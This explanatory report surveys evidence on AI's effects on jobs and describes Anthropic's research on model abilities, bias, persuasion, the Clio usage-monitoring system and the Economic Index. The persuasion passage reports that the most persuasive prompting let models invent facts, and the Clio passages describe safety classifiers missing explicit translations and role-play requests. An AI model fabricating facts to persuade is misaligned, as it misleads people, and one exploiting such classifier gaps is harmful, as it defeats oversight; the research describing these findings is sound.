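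By 2022 OpenAI had seen large productivity gains in copywriting and summarisation, as well as some jobs lost and others created, but said it did not understand the net effect. Researchers now have much better data, and have found the clearest signs of harm among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After adjusting for changes affecting whole firms, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, notes that the gap comes mostly from weaker hiring, and that the Stanford researchers leave open how much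 of it AI caused.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. Using chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than about 1%. The two findings can both be true, because an average over people who already have jobs is weak evidence about graduates who never got one. The Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents could take over long tasks.

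By contrast, Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that the heaviest adopters were adding staff, based on a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs. WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026), apparently about the same study, puts the growth at 10% over two years. Entry-level hiring rose by 12% at the firms that invested most. However, many of these firms were fast-growing and venture-backed. Such firms buy new software and hire at the same time, and they may also be taking business from shrinking competitors.

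Layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs because they can overstate or understate it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that employers had attributed 55,000 American job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, only 4.5% of the total. Even that figure may be too high, because the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected some firms of presenting ordinary cuts, such as those after over-hiring, as good news about technology. But a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that human resources executives see the effects of AI more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

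Economists at AI companies have reached similar conclusions. In a March 2026 paper, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers highly exposed to AI, but "suggestive evidence" of slower hiring of young workers. According to Fortune (2026), the company's economist Peter McCrory still saw no significant effect on the American labour market in July, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

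That autumn the company published two closer studies. The first, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), examined its own workforce. By August, agents directed by employees logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the main result, that junior people had fallen from 27% of technical hires to 9% since early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. But the company had tripled in size, and if its technical teams grew at the same rate, they employed about twice as many juniors as before.

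Shares alone can't show that AI was the reason, since a growing company may want more experienced people anyway. Managers' accounts are better evidence. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, describes an internal survey in April 2026 in which about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. But few employers resemble Anthropic, which makes the product and has strong reasons to use it heavily. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing.

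The second study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), covered other employers, with 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, according to Neely's account, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Ten were hiring more, mainly to introduce AI tools. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%.

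Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the proportions are not estimates for the whole economy. All 58 were also customers of the company asking the questions, and people are not always good at judging how many staff they would have hired without AI. Faisal also writes that contractors, especially those abroad, were the first to lose work, and they would not appear in the low count of American employees who lost their jobs.

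The workshop participant who did not want companies to decide alone had a point, and these studies make it more pressing. Neely observes that a company can stop hiring without announcing it or consulting anyone, and that nobody is in a position to object. One of the 58 companies decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. Writing and defending those queries also teaches junior analysts to question the results.

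## What did the report's authors go on to study at Anthropic?

Three of the four authors later worked at Anthropic. Clark left OpenAI before the workshop report came out. According to Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), a profile on a Chinese business site, he and the other founders of Anthropic announced their departure at a staff meeting in December 2020. Clark then recruited Ganguli, who started the company's Societal Impacts team as its only member. Tamkin had joined by 2023, when the team had only three people. Field reports that he had moved to alignment research by December 2025.

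Brundage stayed at OpenAI until October 2024 and then worked independently on AI policy. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

### Testing models before release

Workshop participants had asked how researchers could find the limits of what a model can do. Ganguli and Clark's first answer was that nobody can find them all in advance. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model's overall error falls smoothly with scale, while particular abilities can appear with little warning. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. The paper compares this difference in predictability to the weather, because a season's average is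 easier to predict than the weather on any one day.

Some of that suddenness comes from the scoring. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing marking can make steady progress look abrupt. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit, which is a much steadier climb. But anyone who needs the sum needs every digit to be right, and a developer who had tested only the smaller models would still have underestimated the large one.

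Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models for an ability that no developer had set out to create. They gave the models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio was 1.5 without race and 1.92 for COMPAS. The model made fewer of these errors than COMPAS for both groups, but its errors were split less equally between them.

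The researchers opposed using language models for this purpose. They chose it for the experiment because the harm was obvious, and they expected subtler cases to go unnoticed. The experiment is an example of the "capability surface" that one workshop participant had described.

The next study was more encouraging. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model trained with human feedback would give less biased answers if told to. Their three tests covered stereotypes in multiple-choice questions, the pronouns a model chose for different occupations, and admission to a law course. In the admissions test, where they changed only the student's race, the largest model favoured white students by about 3 percentage points. When they told it not to discriminate and had it reason before answering, it overshot and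 favoured Black students by about 7 points.

This ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters and generally grew with size and further training. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models lack moral sensitivity and make poor use of outside feedback while correcting themselves. An instruction may therefore improve the answer without the model reliably recognizing what was wrong with the first one.

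Tamkin, Ganguli and others then studied discrimination across many more decisions in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They used a language model to help devise 70 situations in which an organisation might rely on AI, such as approving a loan. They varied the person's age, sex and race to produce 9,450 prompts, and compared the odds of a favourable answer with those for a 60-year-old white man. Claude 2.0 was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to favour older people. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to consider how to avoid discriminating, greatly reduced the differences.

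The direction is nearly the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found when they had GPT-4 assign people to clerical or supervisory jobs. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed, but they suggest that a developer can't measure bias once and assume the result holds for every use. Hypothetical decisions also don't show what a real organisation would do with the model's recommendation.

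In April 2024 the team tested persuasion, a subject on which the workshop's participants had disagreed. For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Esin Durmus and colleagues, including Tamkin, Clark and Ganguli, recruited 3,832 people. Each rated a claim on a seven-point scale, read an argument for it by a person or a model, and then rated the claim again. The 56 claims covered 28 topics on which people were unlikely to have fixed opinions. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones, and the difference between Claude 3 Opus and the human writers was not statistically significant. The most persuasive prompting method allowed the model to invent facts.

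That was an early sign of the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy that Hackenburg's team later measured on a much larger scale. But people's minds are easier to change on an unfamiliar subject, and the participants gave their second rating right after reading a single argument.

### Observing use with Clio

By then millions of people were using Claude, and the team knew little about what they were doing with it. Reading their conversations would have invaded their privacy, and there were far too many to read anyway. The team built a system called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which uses Claude to do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the steps:

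1. Clio extracts features from each conversation, such as its language, its length and a short description of the task. The instructions tell the model to leave out private information.
2. It converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that lie close together. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details. Another check removes any group whose summary still contains some.
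4. Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow, and analysts see only these groups. They might start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

To test the grouping, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which makes it practical to repeat the analysis often.

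*CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output, which could be possible even after a clean audit. Anthropic's safety staff also use Clio without some of these protections. They keep the small groups and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised people may see those results.

Clio's main advantage for safety is that it compares conversations, while a classifier usually judges them one at a time. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but they all came from a spam network, which Anthropic removed. Analysts also found accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

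They then looked for mistakes by the classifiers that Anthropic already used. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of requests for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless requests, including help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Claude may still have refused requests that the classifiers missed.

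This supports the workshop's view that developers need to respond to problems after release. But Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it could miss a single very dangerous request. It also can't establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation ended.

### Measuring work with the Economic Index

The workshop had asked which jobs AI should take over. The same tool let Anthropic at least find out which tasks people were already giving it. The Economic Index began in February 2025. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues matched a million conversations to O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 tasks, in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025). Because choosing from the whole list at once would be unwieldy, Claude worked down from broad categories to the closest task.

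Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, and those from arts, design and media for 10.3%. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the listed tasks, but they used it for three-quarters or more in only 4%.

Handa and colleagues also classified conversations by how people worked with Claude. They counted a conversation as automation if the user handed over a complete task ("directive") or mainly reported results back to the model, such as successive error messages ("feedback loop"). They counted it as augmentation if the user refined a piece of work with Claude, used it to learn about something, or asked it to check work the user had done. By this measure, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation.

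The figures describe what people ask Claude to do, not what happens in their jobs, so the division is less clear than it looks. A programmer who copies Claude's code into an editor and rewrites half of it would still appear to have automated the task. A conversation about a dietitian's work may come from someone planning dinner.

Anthropic (2026) reported in March that augmentation had risen slightly in Claude's consumer product, while coding was moving to the API, where work is more automated. By then people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. That figure combines every sample taken so far, so it isn't directly comparable with the original 36%.

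Anthropic changed its methods further in June 2026, when long tasks in Claude Code, its programming agent, and Cowork, a similar tool for other work, had become common:

| | First report, 2025 | June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Seven-day periods | Some conversations every day |
| Main products | Claude.ai, free and Pro accounts | Chat and Cowork, with some results for Claude Code and the API |
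| Example of a feedback loop | Reporting successive coding errors | Asking for an edited email, then a more casual version |
| Automation share | 43% | No overall figure in the main text |

In 2025, asking Claude for a draft and then for changes was the standard example of refining work together, which counted as augmentation. If the new example leads the classifier to treat such requests as feedback loops, which count as automation, the automation share could rise even if people use Claude the same way.

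The June report better describes what people produce. A new classifier identified an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). The report also shows how much people delegate. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 people. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job. The people who delegated most to AI were more optimistic about their pay and prospects, and they reported learning from it as often as other users did. But the respondents were regular users who chose to answer, and only 12% were women. People also may not notice their own skills fading.

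Judy Hanwen Shen and Tamkin tested learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could have been due to chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write everything. The experiment was small and covered one short session, but a quiz is better evidence of learning than people's own impressions.

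### The Anthropic Institute

In 2026 the company brought this work into a new Anthropic Institute under Clark, who became head of public benefit. According to Anthropic, the institute combined three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs and the wider economy. The founding hires included the economist Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Public policy, which promotes the company's positions to governments, remained a separate department.

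The institute's stated purpose is to share information with the public that only the builders of advanced AI have. Clark has also used his position to argue for restraint. In September 2026 he described slowing AI development as a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, NPR). The following month, just after Forbes estimated his wealth at $15.5 billion, he told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that AI needed stricter regulation, according to Huxiu.

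### Can a company study its own product?

Clark's wealth illustrates the conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that the research is wrong. Anthropic pays the researchers, controls the data and must approve what they publish. The first Economic Index paper's co-authors include Amodei, the chief executive, and the co-founders Clark and Jared Kaplan. A university researcher would be freer to publish an awkward finding but probably couldn't make one, because the conversations are on Anthropic's computers.

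Ganguli told Field that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" and share them with the public. Asked whether executives would support work that made the company look bad, he replied, "I've never felt not supported by our executive or leadership team". Some of the published work supports his account. The Clio paper described failures in Anthropic's safeguards, and the employment studies reported less hiring of junior staff, including at Anthropic.

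Those examples are only partly reassuring. A company can admit that a filter is weak, fix it, and often get some credit for candour. A finding that its main product harmed many of its customers would be a harder test, and outsiders can't know whether the company has held back a study. When Field visited, the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000, and most of them wanted their research to influence the products more. The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure* raised the possibility that the team would quietly disappear, as others in the industry had, but the team was still publishing in August 2026.

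Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that spring in which three outside groups designed their own studies. The groups were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each studied roughly 250,000 conversations using Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio, and saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that would help people misuse Claude, but otherwise agreed not to interfere with unwelcome findings. It also released the aggregate data.

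The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, though, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, but the estimate depends on Claude's guesses about how long the work would have taken without it.

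The pilot let outside researchers choose the questions, which made the research more independent, but gave them little ability to check the answers. Claude sorts the conversations into categories, which can be misleading if a question is badly worded. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups had to practise on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that contains more casual and creative use. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described ways around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of each study, and Anthropic told the researchers when it had done so.

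Clio's other main limitation is that it can't show what people do after a conversation, and access to aggregate data doesn't change that. If someone asks Claude whether to sign a contract, neither Anthropic nor the outside researchers can see whether the person signed it or how it turned out. Finding out would require following people, with their consent, after they close the chat and comparing them with similar people who made the decision without AI.
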